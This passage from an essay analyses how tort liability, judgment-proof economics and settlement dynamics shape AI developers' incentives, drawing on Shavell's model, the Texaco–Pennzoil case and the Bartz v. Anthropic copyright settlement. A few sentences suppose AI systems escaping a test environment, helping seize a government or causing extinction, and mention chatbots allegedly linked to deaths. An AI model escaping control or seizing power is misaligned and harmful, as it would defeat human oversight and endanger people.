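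Courts generally award less. Damages for wrongful death mainly replace the income and support a family has lost, and in many states they also compensate for lost companionship. The federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, which based its awards largely on lost earnings, paid families an average of about $2 million per death.

| Deaths | Loss at $13 million each | Damages at $2 million each |
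|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $13 billion | $2 billion |
| 10,000 | $130 billion | $20 billion |
| 100,000 | $1.3 trillion | $200 billion |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | $2 trillion |

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to help make a virus that kills 100,000 people. The agencies' figure of $13 million per death puts the loss at $1.3 trillion, but if courts awarded $2 million per death, the developer would owe $200 billion. Even a developer that could pay the full amount would bear only about 15% of the loss, so it would have no financial reason to take some precautions that were worth their cost.

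In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that an AI system could help someone cause more damage than either Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, or COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. He also argues that no AI company is likely to be able to pay for harm on that scale by itself.

### How much of the loss victims could recover

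Victims could be legally entitled to much less than they lost, for example after an attack on a power grid. Hurricane Katrina flooded and wrecked buildings, whereas a cyberattack that cut off electricity for two weeks might break very little and do most of its damage by closing businesses. Under the economic loss rule, people generally cannot sue for negligence over lost income alone, without an injury or damage to their own property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. BP had to pay for many such losses only because Congress had passed a law on oil spills.

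The same rule would exclude much of the cost of a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers attributed nearly half of their 2020 estimate of $16 trillion to lost economic output.

Judges also sometimes limit liability because it would be enormous, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. A tenant who fell on his building's dark stairs during the 1977 New York City blackout sued the electricity company, though he had no contract with it for lighting the stairs. The state's highest court rejected his claim in 1985, partly to avoid exposing the company to claims from millions of people. The company had been grossly negligent, so the decision protected it from paying for harm that better care might have prevented.

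Victims must also prove causation. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. In the suicide cases, the families know which chatbot their relatives used, but they still have to persuade a jury that it contributed to the deaths. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times.

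If a criminal causes the injury, the developer can argue that the crime breaks the chain of causation. Courts now tend to accept this argument only if the crime was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies have acknowledged the danger of serious misuse, which makes it harder for them to call such misuse unforeseeable. However, some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, and states could differ in how they treat AI developers.

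The Florida State University shooting case may test this. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow suing OpenAI has replied that the First Amendment's free speech protections do not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

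Section 230, a 1996 federal law, gives online services immunity for content that someone else provides. It does not cover anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content, and Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* describes the argument that AI companies therefore fall outside the immunity. The argument seems strong when a chatbot composes its own sentences, but it is weaker when the system only passes on text from a website.

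Courts have resolved few of these questions for AI so far. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a suit proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old. She treated the app as a product and declined to hold at that stage that its output was protected speech. The case later settled on confidential terms. Also in May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation suit in Georgia brought by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, in which the only person known to have read the statement had not believed it.

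Rulings in the injury cases against OpenAI have mostly concerned procedure. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports, for example, that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Suzanne Adams's son while the state case went ahead. A state judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), but the order was a temporary measure to prevent harm and did not decide whether the company owed damages.

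Most injury claims also cannot become a class action like *Bartz*. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people who had worked with asbestos, because their exposure, illnesses and legal positions varied too much. Injured people therefore usually bring separate claims, which courts coordinate, as California has done with the ChatGPT cases. Having to sue separately discourages people with small losses, but it would matter much less after a disaster with many deaths, because a family with a $2 million claim can find a lawyer.

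Together, these limits can greatly reduce what a developer expects to pay. Suppose an attack on the grid costs $125 billion, but $100 billion of that is lost business for which nobody can recover damages. Only $25 billion is recoverable. If the victims of half of those remaining losses never sue or cannot prove that AI was involved, the developer's exposure is $12.5 billion. If there is also an even chance that the court blames only the attacker, the expected payment is about $6 billion, or 5% of the harm. Punitive damages could raise the sum if a jury found the developer reckless, though the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional. With figures like these, the developer would have far too little financial incentive to take care, even if it could pay every judgment in full.

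### When no court is left

Damages cannot deter a harm that leaves nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%. At $13 million per life, damages for eight billion deaths would total about $100 quadrillion, but the developer would expect to pay nothing.

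The company's staff and owners would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful. But they would have that reason even without liability, and it covers only their own lives and those of people they care about. Liability can also fail without everyone dying. If an AI system, or a group of people using one, took control of the government, the victims might survive but have no court able to enforce a judgment.

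Liability for smaller accidents can still reduce the risk of extinction when the same precautions prevent both. A developer that secures its test environment to avoid paying for damage from an escaped computer worm also makes a worse escape less likely. But the developer gains nothing financially from a precaution that would help only in the worst case, so the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one.

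## What does a company do when the harm it may cause exceeds what it can lose?

A company cannot lose more than it owns, however large the judgment against it. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages it might owe, even if it could pay a large part of them. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell points out that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000, since either would take everything. His model predicts that judgment-proof injurers will generally take too little care, engage too much in risky activities and buy too little insurance. Later economists found cases in which such injurers would take too much care instead.

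### Shavell's model

Society does best when spending on care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)L*, is as small as possible, where *L* is the harm from an accident. Shavell assumes that each extra dollar of care reduces the probability *p(x)* by less than the one before. He then gives the company assets of *y*, which are less than *L*, so it can never pay more than *y* for an accident. If a strictly liable company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average cost, it in effect minimises a different sum:

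*x + p(x)y*

From society's point of view, the company should keep spending on care until another dollar reduces the expected harm by one dollar. But if its assets are a tenth of the harm, that last dollar saves the company only ten cents, so it stops sooner. A company with fewer assets takes less care, and one with few enough takes none.

In the earlier example of an accident that costs 100, moderate care cost 3 and cut the probability from 15% to 10%. A company with assets of 50 would expect to pay 7.5 without care and 5 with it. The saving of 2.5 is less than the cost of 3, so the company takes no care. It would take moderate care only if its assets were more than 60.

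A shortage of assets also leads to too much activity. In that example, two rounds of the activity were best for society, and the third brought a gain of 9. The company with assets of 50 goes ahead with the third round because, without care, it expects to lose at most 7.5, even though the expected harm is 15. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because it has only $100 million to lose. An AI developer might release a risky model for the same reason.

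Insurance could give a company more to lose, since a careful insurer would charge it for the full risk. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought full coverage for a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Buying even a little insurance can leave the buyer worse off. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives another example, in which someone with $10,000 has a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, their expected cost is $1,000. Buying $1,000 of insurance costs $100 and leaves $9,900 at risk, which raises the expected cost to $1,090. The buyer still loses everything in an accident, and only the victim gains from the policy.

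In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral company never insures voluntarily if it has too few assets to pay for all the harm it may cause. A risk-averse company, which would pay extra to avoid uncertainty, insures only if its assets are above a certain level. Under negligence, a company that is sure of meeting the legal standard doesn't need insurance. The lack of voluntary insurance is one reason governments sometimes make it compulsory.

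The problem is easiest to see in small companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to businesses that sell legal help from AI systems. Many of these businesses are young and have limited funds. Their terms of service often limit what customers can claim, which further weakens the threat of liability.

### How rich must a developer be?

A large company can also be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, and its developer could halve that chance by spending $2 billion on security. The expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the precaution would save society more than it costs.

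Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the developer's chance of losing its assets by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth more than $2 billion to the developer only if its assets exceed $400 billion.

Now suppose the rule is negligence and courts count this precaution as part of reasonable care. A developer that takes it owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so the precaution removes the whole 1% chance of losing its assets. The developer will take the precaution if its assets exceed $200 billion.

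| Developer's assets | Value of the precaution to it under strict liability | Value to it under negligence | When it spends the $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | Never |
| $300 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion | Only under negligence |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | Under either rule |

The thresholds differ because a developer that spends $2 billion still has a 0.5% chance of ruin under strict liability, but is free from liability under negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, describe this as two opposing subsidies. A careless developer benefits because it can't pay for all the harm, but under negligence a careful one benefits because it doesn't have to pay for any of it.

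Court mistakes would reduce the advantage of a negligence rule. If a careful developer had an even chance of being wrongly held negligent, the threshold would rise from $200 billion to about $267 billion. The rule also doesn't prevent excessive activity, since a developer that spent the $2 billion might release a system whose benefits were smaller than the remaining $5 billion of expected harm.

Gaps in the law raise both thresholds. If the victims had only an even chance of proving that the AI system caused their losses, the developer would need $800 billion under strict liability or $400 billion under negligence before the precaution was worth its cost.

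### When more harm costs nothing more

If penalties rise with the amount of harm, someone who has already done some harm still has a reason not to do more. Economists call this marginal deterrence. It disappears once a company expects to lose everything anyway.

If a developer worth $60 billion pirated 400,000 books, damages at the maximum award of $150,000 per work would equal its entire value. Each further book would add another $150,000 in damages, but the developer's owners would have nothing more to lose.

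In practice, some deterrence would remain, because a court might award much less than the maximum. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per book, the developer would have to copy 80 million books before damages reached $60 billion. Suppose the developer is sure to lose in court, and expects the maximum award with 10% probability and the minimum with 90%. Each of the first 400,000 books adds $15,675 to its expected payment. Each one after that adds only $675, because the maximum award would already have ruined it, but that is still far more than the price of a book.

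This may help explain why Anthropic started buying books in 2024, when it already held millions of pirated files. A company certain of ruin would have gained nothing by buying books instead of pirating more. But Anthropic could reasonably have expected to win, settle or face a low damages award, and in each of those cases it would benefit from not pirating more.

Marginal deterrence matters even more for disasters. If the $60 billion developer has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, its expected payment is $600 million. Halving the harm to $500 billion would save society an expected $5 billion, but the developer's expected payment would stay at $600 million unless the harm fell below $60 billion.

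Shavell's model leaves this out because it assumes that care affects only the probability of an accident. Care can also make accidents less severe, as lifeboats do. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, compare the two with an injurer that has assets of 100:

- If carelessness raises the probability of an accident that costs 120 from 10% to 20%, the expected harm rises from 12 to 24. The injurer's expected payment doubles too, from 10 to 20.
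- If carelessness raises the cost of the accident from 120 to 240, and the probability stays at 10%, the expected harm again rises from 12 to 24. The injurer's expected payment stays at 10.

A judgment-proof company still has a fairly strong reason to make accidents rarer, but no reason to make them slightly less harmful. It will either limit the harm as much as society would want or not limit it at all.

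Suppose an emergency shutdown system would cost $1 billion and limit the $1,000 billion disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening, to $40 billion. A developer with $100 billion could pay for all the remaining harm. But it would spend $1 billion on the system and an average of $400 million on damages, for a total of $1.4 billion. Without the system, it would have a 1% chance of losing its $100 billion, an average loss of only $1 billion, so it would rather risk bankruptcy. Under strict liability, only a developer with more than $140 billion would buy the system.

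Higher damages can further weaken the incentive to invest in safety. If courts doubled the damages as a punishment, a developer with the shutdown system would owe $80 billion after an accident, while one without it would still lose everything. The company value above which the system is worth buying would rise from $140 billion to $180 billion.

*Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) found that banning judgment-proof people from an activity altogether could be the best policy when the size of an accident depends on the care taken.

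### When a company takes too much care

The developer that refuses to buy a shutdown system may spend too much on reducing the probability of the disaster. Suppose it could also pay $300 million for a safety test that halves that probability. The table shows the average cost of each choice to a developer with $100 billion and to society as a whole.

| Precautions | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
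|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Test only | $0.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Shutdown system only | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Both | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Society does best with the shutdown system alone. Adding the test would cost $300 million and prevent only $200 million of expected harm. The developer instead chooses the test alone, because the test halves its chance of losing the $100 billion it has at stake. An outsider who saw how thoroughly the company tests its models might conclude that liability was working, although the expected cost to society is almost four times what it would be with the shutdown system alone.

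Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this a substitution effect. It can change a company's behaviour even if the company could have paid for all the harm had it taken the right precautions.

A company can also take too much care when it pays for that care out of its own assets. Shavell assumed that care does not use up the injurer's assets, which is realistic for a driver who pays attention to the road, but companies mostly have to spend money on care. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that a company at risk of bankruptcy might then take either too little care or too much.

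Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that if an accident would take everything the company has, victims cannot collect the money it has already spent on care. Each dollar of care therefore costs the company only *1 − p(x)* dollars on average, and the company minimises *x + p(x)(y − x)* instead of Shavell's sum.

Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of harm, and a $12 million precaution would cut its probability from 50% to 40%. The precaution is wasteful, since it prevents only $10 million of expected harm. But a company with exactly $100 million would take it. Without the precaution, the company expects to lose $50 million. With it, the company spends $12 million and has a 40% chance of losing its remaining $88 million, for a total expected loss of $47.2 million. The company saves money partly because victims of an accident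 would collect $88 million instead of $100 million.

Under strict liability, companies with between $72 million and $107 million would take this precaution, while poorer and richer ones would not. In Shavell's model, greater wealth always brings more care, but here it does not. A very poor company cannot spend too much on care because it does not have the money.

This effect is very small when accidents are unlikely, as Shavell noted in 2005. In the $1,000 billion example, the chance of disaster after the $2 billion precaution is 0.5%, so the developer gets a discount of only 0.5% on the precaution. The precaution effectively costs it $1.99 billion, and the threshold under strict liability falls from $400 billion to $398 billion.

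Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, found that the excess spending depends on quite specific assumptions, and concluded that it is likely to be too small to matter even when those assumptions hold. That seems right for rare catastrophes, where the discount is tiny. The substitution effect is harder to dismiss, since it arises in the shutdown system example even though the disaster has only a 1% chance of happening.

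Negligence should prevent both kinds of excess if courts set the standard correctly, because a company gains nothing by doing more than the law requires. However, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, the opposite of Shavell's result. Miceli and Segerson still favour negligence in one respect, because it leads companies to take the right amount of care over a wider range of wealth.

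Miceli and Segerson show that the cost of suing can also distort care under either rule. Victims will not sue a company if they would collect less than their legal costs. A small company may therefore spend heavily on care partly so that it has too little left to be worth suing. Once it is rich enough to be worth suing anyway, this reason disappears and its care can drop suddenly.

### Gambling near insolvency

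The discussion so far has covered a company choosing its precautions before anything has gone wrong. If the company already faces a claim it cannot pay, its owners may gain from taking a bad risk.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and owes $12 billion after losing a lawsuit. If it does nothing, the claimants get $10 billion and the owners get nothing. Instead, the developer could bet on a project with a 20% chance of turning its $10 billion into $20 billion and an 80% chance of leaving it with $5 billion.

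| | If it does nothing | Average result if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | $0 | $1.6 billion |
| Claimants | $10 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $8 billion |

The gamble destroys $2 billion of value on average, but the owners gain from it because the claimants bear the losses. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

An AI developer might gamble by rushing out a more capable model in the hope that its revenue would pay the judgment. If the model then injured people, the owners would have nothing more to lose, so a huge copyright claim could make a developer less careful about injuries. Suppose a developer worth $60 billion has an even chance of losing everything in a copyright case. Without the case, a precaution that cuts the probability of a separate disaster by half a percentage point would be worth $300 million to the developer's owners. With the case pending,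 it is worth only $150 million, because they have an even chance of losing the company anyway.

The law does not reliably prevent such gambles. Licht (2021) describes directors' duties when a company is close to insolvency as notoriously murky, with boundaries that courts admit are hard to identify. Licht adds that managers tend to continue failing projects without good reason. A company may therefore take bad risks even if nobody is deliberately gambling with the claimants' money.

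Not every company in trouble will gamble. If the developer in the example expected to win its lawsuit and had a profitable business, its owners would have a lot to lose and might become more cautious.

### What the model leaves out

Shavell's basic model treats the company's assets as fixed, but a company can put assets out of its victims' reach. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes one way to do this, which is to borrow through secured loans that rank ahead of victims' claims. The model also omits several other influences on care, some of which make companies more careful than it predicts.

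Future profit can give a company more reason to take care. Shavell acknowledged in 2005 that if an activity brings in money that could go to victims, the injurer has more at stake and will generally take more care. A company's owners can also lose profits it has not yet earned. Suppose investors value a developer at $500 billion, although its net assets are only $60 billion. If the owners could lose only the net assets, the $2 billion precaution would not be worth its cost to them under either rule. If ruin would cost them the full $500 billion, the precaution would be worth taking even under strict liability. But future profits can also encourage risk if the company has to act recklessly to earn them.

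Managers have reason to avoid bankruptcy because it can leave them without jobs and damage their careers, and a founder may have most of their wealth in the company. In Shavell's model, a risk-averse injurer with assets close to the possible harm would probably take more care than society needs. Ordinary shareholders have less reason to fear one company's failure because they can spread their money over many. But managers may neglect distant dangers if their pay depends on this year's profits.

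Reputation matters most when a company's own customers are at risk. According to Shavell, customers who understand the danger will pay more for a safer product, which gives the company a reason to make it safer even if it could never pay the damages. This incentive does not protect strangers harmed by someone else's use of the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) similarly argues that market pressure is weaker for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also notes that a serious AI accident could damage the whole industry's reputation. The developer that caused it would bear only part of that damage, so it would have too little reason to prevent the accident.

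Competition can make precautions more expensive for a developer. Suppose the $2 billion precaution also delays a product, and the developer loses $4 billion in profits to a competitor. Society loses little from the delay if the competitor serves those customers equally well, but the precaution now costs the developer $6 billion. Under strict liability, it reduces the developer's expected payment by at most $5 billion, so even a developer that could pay the full $1,000 billion would not take it. Under negligence, a developer would take it only if it had more than $600 billion to lose.

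## How do cases settle when losing would bankrupt the company?

Most lawsuits settle, because a trial is expensive and neither side can be sure of winning. Claimants will accept no less than they expect to gain from a trial after paying their lawyers, and a defendant will pay no more than it expects to lose at trial in damages and legal fees. Any settlement falls between those two sums, and both change when the claim exceeds everything the company owns.

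### The bargaining range

Suppose claimants sue a developer for $100 billion and have a 10% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $100 million in legal fees. If the developer could pay in full, the expected award would be $10 billion. The claimants would accept anything above $9.9 billion, and the developer would pay anything below $10.1 billion.

Now suppose the developer is worth only $60 billion to its owners, and bankruptcy would drive away so many customers and researchers that the claimants would collect $40 billion. Investors can also raise the settlement by holding back new money until the case ends. If the delay costs the developer $2 billion, it will pay that much more to settle.

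| Developer's position | Least the claimants accept | Most the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $100 billion | $9.9 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Worth $60 billion, of which claimants could collect $40 billion | $3.9 billion | $6.1 billion |
| The same, and the lawsuit holds up its fundraising | $3.9 billion | $8.1 billion |

In the second row, the likely settlement is about half that in the first. Raising the claim to $1,000 billion would not change it, because the plaintiffs could not collect any more. Creditors in a bankruptcy sometimes take shares instead of cash, but shares in a company whose staff are leaving may not be worth much. In the third row, the developer will pay more than the $6 billion it could expect to lose in a judgment, and managers who fear for their jobs may agree to pay even more.

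Appeal bonds can add to the pressure to settle. A defendant that loses at trial usually has to post a bond guaranteeing payment if its appeal fails, or the winner can start seizing its assets. Suppose the 10% chance of losing reflects a 20% chance of losing at trial and a 50% chance of reversing that verdict on appeal. A developer that cannot post the bond might not survive long enough to win the appeal. Its chance of ruin is then closer to 20%, and the most it will pay to settle, leaving aside the fundraising delay, rises from $6.1 billion to about $12.1 billion.

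Settlement therefore gives a developer much the same incentives as a trial would. The developer settles for less if its precautions make it less likely to lose in court, but not if they only reduce harm that it could not have paid for.

### Texaco and the bond it could not post

In January 1984, the oil company Pennzoil believed it had a deal to buy three-sevenths of Getty Oil. Texaco then bought all of Getty with a higher offer, and Pennzoil sued Texaco for interfering with the contract. In November 1985, a Houston jury awarded Pennzoil $10.53 billion, including $3 billion in punitive damages. Texaco's shares were worth roughly $9 billion before the verdict.

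Texas law at the time required a bond of more than $13 billion, covering the whole judgment plus interest, and Texaco could not get one. It persuaded a federal court in New York to stop Pennzoil from seizing its assets, but in April 1987 the US Supreme Court held that the federal courts should not have intervened. A Texas appeals court had cut the punitive damages by $2 billion, but interest had brought the total back up to about $10.3 billion.

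Texaco offered $2 billion to settle. Pennzoil's chairman, Hugh Liedtke, said his advisers thought $3 billion to $5 billion would be fair. The talks failed, some suppliers began demanding cash in advance, and Texaco filed for bankruptcy six days after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision. A bankruptcy filing automatically stops creditors from seizing assets, so Texaco could continue its appeal without a bond. In November the Texas Supreme Court refused to hear the case, and in December the companies settled for $3 billion, about 29% of the judgment.

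Texaco could have paid much more than $3 billion. Pennzoil accepted a discount even after winning in the Texas courts, because Texaco could still appeal to the US Supreme Court and the bankruptcy might have lasted for years. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers found in *The Costs of Conflict Resolution and Financial Distress* (1988) that Pennzoil's shareholders gained only about 30 cents for each dollar Texaco's shareholders lost during the dispute. Legal fees and disruption to Texaco's business probably account for much of the difference.

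A failing AI developer might do worse than Texaco, which could keep running its oil fields and refineries in bankruptcy. A company that needs new investment every year, and whose researchers can leave for a competitor, has less to keep it going. Appeal bonds are now less of an obstacle, though, because Texas has capped them since 2003 and federal judges can accept less than the full amount.

### Thirty-nine days from class certification to a deal

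Anthropic raised the same fear of having to post a bond in *Bartz*. Alsup certified the class on July 17, 2025, and a week later the company asked him to halt the case while it appealed. In its motion, Anthropic (2025) warned that damages could threaten its business and said it might have to negotiate a settlement "regardless of the strength of its case". It also described itself as the smallest of the companies facing such suits.

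On July 31 Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification. In its petition, the company complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors’ Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, said that Anthropic had raised $15 billion and expected to lose money in 2025 on revenue of at most $5 billion. Rao thought it "very unlikely" that the company could get a bond for the maximum damages, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic appeals largest copyright class action certification*.

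The authors suing Anthropic replied that an agreement to cap the bond at $5 billion undercut this claim, according to Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025). The cap does weaken Anthropic's argument considerably, though $5 billion was still a third of all the money the company had raised.

NetChoice (2025), a trade association of online businesses, also supported the appeal, arguing that the threat of ruinous damages would force settlements that shaped fair use for a whole industry before appeals courts could rule on it. Authors Alliance (2025), joined by library and digital rights groups, filed a brief asking the Ninth Circuit to review the class, which could bind rightsholders who had never chosen to sue.

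Alsup denied the stay in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic had piled "assumption upon assumption" in predicting its ruin, since a jury might clear the company completely. If it lost badly, he wrote, that would be because "what it did wrong was also big". He also wanted a trial to establish facts that Anthropic had not disclosed, such as which pirated books it had used for training. Anthropic then asked the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay and requested a ruling by September 2, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic files emergency motion asking 9th Circuit to stay Bartz lawsuit* (2025).

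The two sides agreed on the main terms on August 25, before the Ninth Circuit had ruled and 39 days after Alsup certified the class. *Declaration of Court Appointed Class Counsel Rachel Geman and Justin A. Nelson* (Geman and Nelson, 2025), by the authors' lead lawyers, reports that in those weeks Anthropic handed over 1.6 million pages of documents. The authors' lawyers also questioned several of its co-founders and were preparing to question its chief executive. The timing is therefore consistent with Anthropic fearing the damages, what the evidence would show at trial, or both.

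In July the press reported that Anthropic was in talks about a large new funding round, so investors were willing to negotiate while the lawsuit was still open. But the settlement removed a large risk before the round closed. On September 2 the company announced that it had raised another $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, three times its valuation in March.

Alsup refused to approve the deal at a first hearing on September 8. The lawyers had not finished the list of books or worked out how owners would file claims, and he worried that they would impose the deal on authors. The lawyers returned with a complete list and a new claim form, and he gave preliminary approval on September 25. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup stepped back from the bench, granted final approval on July 20, 2026.

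### What $1.5 billion paid for

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of the 482,460 listed books. It would pay $300 million soon after preliminary approval, $300 million soon after final approval, $450 million plus interest within a year of preliminary approval, and another $450 million plus interest within two years of it. By the end of September 2026, $1.05 billion had fallen due. Instalments make a large settlement easier for a young company to afford, but the class bears the risk that the company fails before the last payment.

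By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the listed books, or 91.3%, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Owners of only 1,802 books had validly opted out by the deadline. Even if a court awarded the maximum of $150,000 for each of those books, Anthropic would owe their owners about $270 million, so the settlement reduced a liability that had threatened the company's existence to an amount it could manage.

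Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that the lawyers asked for $300 million in fees, reduced their request to $187.5 million, and received about $101.5 million. That leaves about $3,170 per claimed book before administrative costs, and authors often have to share this money with their publishers. The settlement agreement, quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), required the administrator to send the money within 28 days after the time for appeals ran out.

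In return, the owners gave up only their claims over Anthropic's copying of the listed books, including any copying for training, up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over anything Claude writes and over later conduct. Alsup compared the terms with a settlement over Google's book scanning that another judge had rejected in 2011 because it released future claims. He also noted that the *Bartz* payment per book was about ten times the most Google had proposed (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2025).

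Anthropic also had to destroy its LibGen and PiLiMi files, except those it was legally required to preserve. It did not have to delete any models. The company said that no commercially released model had either collection in its training data, and Martínez-Olguín rejected an author's request that AI models be deleted as outside the settlement's scope.

The payment equaled the expected award from about a 2% chance of the $72 billion maximum, or about four times the total award at the minimum of $750 per book. The 2% figure does not mean that Anthropic had a 2% chance of losing, since each row of this table gives the same expected award of $1.5 billion.

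| Chance that Anthropic loses | Average award per book if it loses |
|---|---|
| 2% | $150,000 |
| 50% | $6,200 |
| 75% | $4,100 |
| 100% | $3,100 |

The lower rows are more realistic. Alsup thought the authors had a strong case on the downloads, but *Wakefield* made the maximum award unlikely to stand.

Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had Anthropic's Claude simulate the damages the company would owe if it lost its copyright case. The simulations gave a 95% chance of more than $1 billion and a 59% chance of more than $10 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s piracy could make its copyright battle existential*. Those figures imply average damages of at least $6.3 billion, so if Anthropic had a 50% chance of losing, the expected award would have been at least twice the settlement. But this is weak evidence that the authors settled cheaply, because Lee ran the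 simulations before the final list of books existed and the results depend heavily on assumptions about juries.

Some authors wanted a trial. Judge Martínez-Olguín replied that the settlement reflected the risks of continuing the case, including years of appeals and changes in "a defendant's financial position". A company can therefore get a discount if it might be unable to pay in several years, even if it can pay today.

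### Did the class action coerce Anthropic?

Critics have long argued that class actions coerce defendants into settling. In 1973 the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly used the term "blackmail settlements" for settlements that companies make because of a small chance of an immense judgment. Judge Richard Posner relied on the phrase in *Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995), a case about blood products that had infected people with HIV.

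The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 trials. Posner estimated that if about 300 pending suits went the same way, the companies might lose 25 of them, at $5 million each, and owe $125 million. With a class of 5,000 people, one jury would instead decide whether they faced $25 billion in liability. Posner thought the companies would settle to avoid that risk even if the claims were weak, and his court ordered the trial judge to undo the class.

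Part of Posner's increase comes from adding people who had not sued. The rest of the argument depends on putting all the claims before one jury. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of winning $10 million from a company worth $3 billion. In separate trials, about 100 would win, and the company would pay around $1 billion and survive. In a single trial, the company would have a 10% chance of owing $10 billion.

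But the company can lose only $3 billion, so its average loss in the single trial is $300 million. Owners who cared only about their average loss would prefer the class action to separate trials. The threat of ruin raises the settlement price only if bankruptcy has other costs or the people in charge are especially afraid of it. The people in charge often are, but Friendly and Posner's argument is weaker for companies that are already judgment-proof than for those that could barely pay.

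The law professor Charles Silver disputes the blackmail theory in *"We're Scared to Death"* (2003). He and other critics argue that a defendant facing a strong claim ought to feel pressure, and that class settlements usually pay far less than the claimants could win. The outcome of the blood products case supports them. After the court undid the class, the companies still settled, paying $100,000 to each of roughly 6,000 infected people or their families. On Posner's figures, each claim was worth about $385,000, based on a one-in-13 chance of winning $5 million. Some of those people might have sued too late to win anything, so part of the discount may have been fair.

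Certification raised the settlement amount in *Bartz*, but a defendant with a 75% chance of losing an average of $4,100 per book would pay $1.5 billion even if losing posed no risk of bankruptcy. The $4,100 figure is a reasonable guess given the past awards that Sprigman examined. The plaintiffs also had evidence of deliberate piracy. According to the certification order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, when a co-founder found that PiLiMi was ready to download, a colleague replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to the pirate library that PiLiMi had copied.

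The settlement amount may have been reasonable, but the coercion argument is stronger on the legal question. Anthropic settled before any appeals court decided whether it had broken the law. It had a serious argument for appeal, because the judge in *Kadrey* had found Meta's pirated downloads to be fair use. Since 1998, defendants have been able to ask an appeals court to review a class certification immediately, partly to relieve the pressure Posner described. Anthropic made that request but settled before the court answered it.

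### What the settlement deters

Anthropic paid to settle claims about how it had acquired the books. Training on books remained fair use under Alsup's ruling. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company's deputy general counsel stressed this when the settlement became final. The settlement therefore gives developers a reason to acquire books lawfully, but not to test their models for dangerous capabilities.

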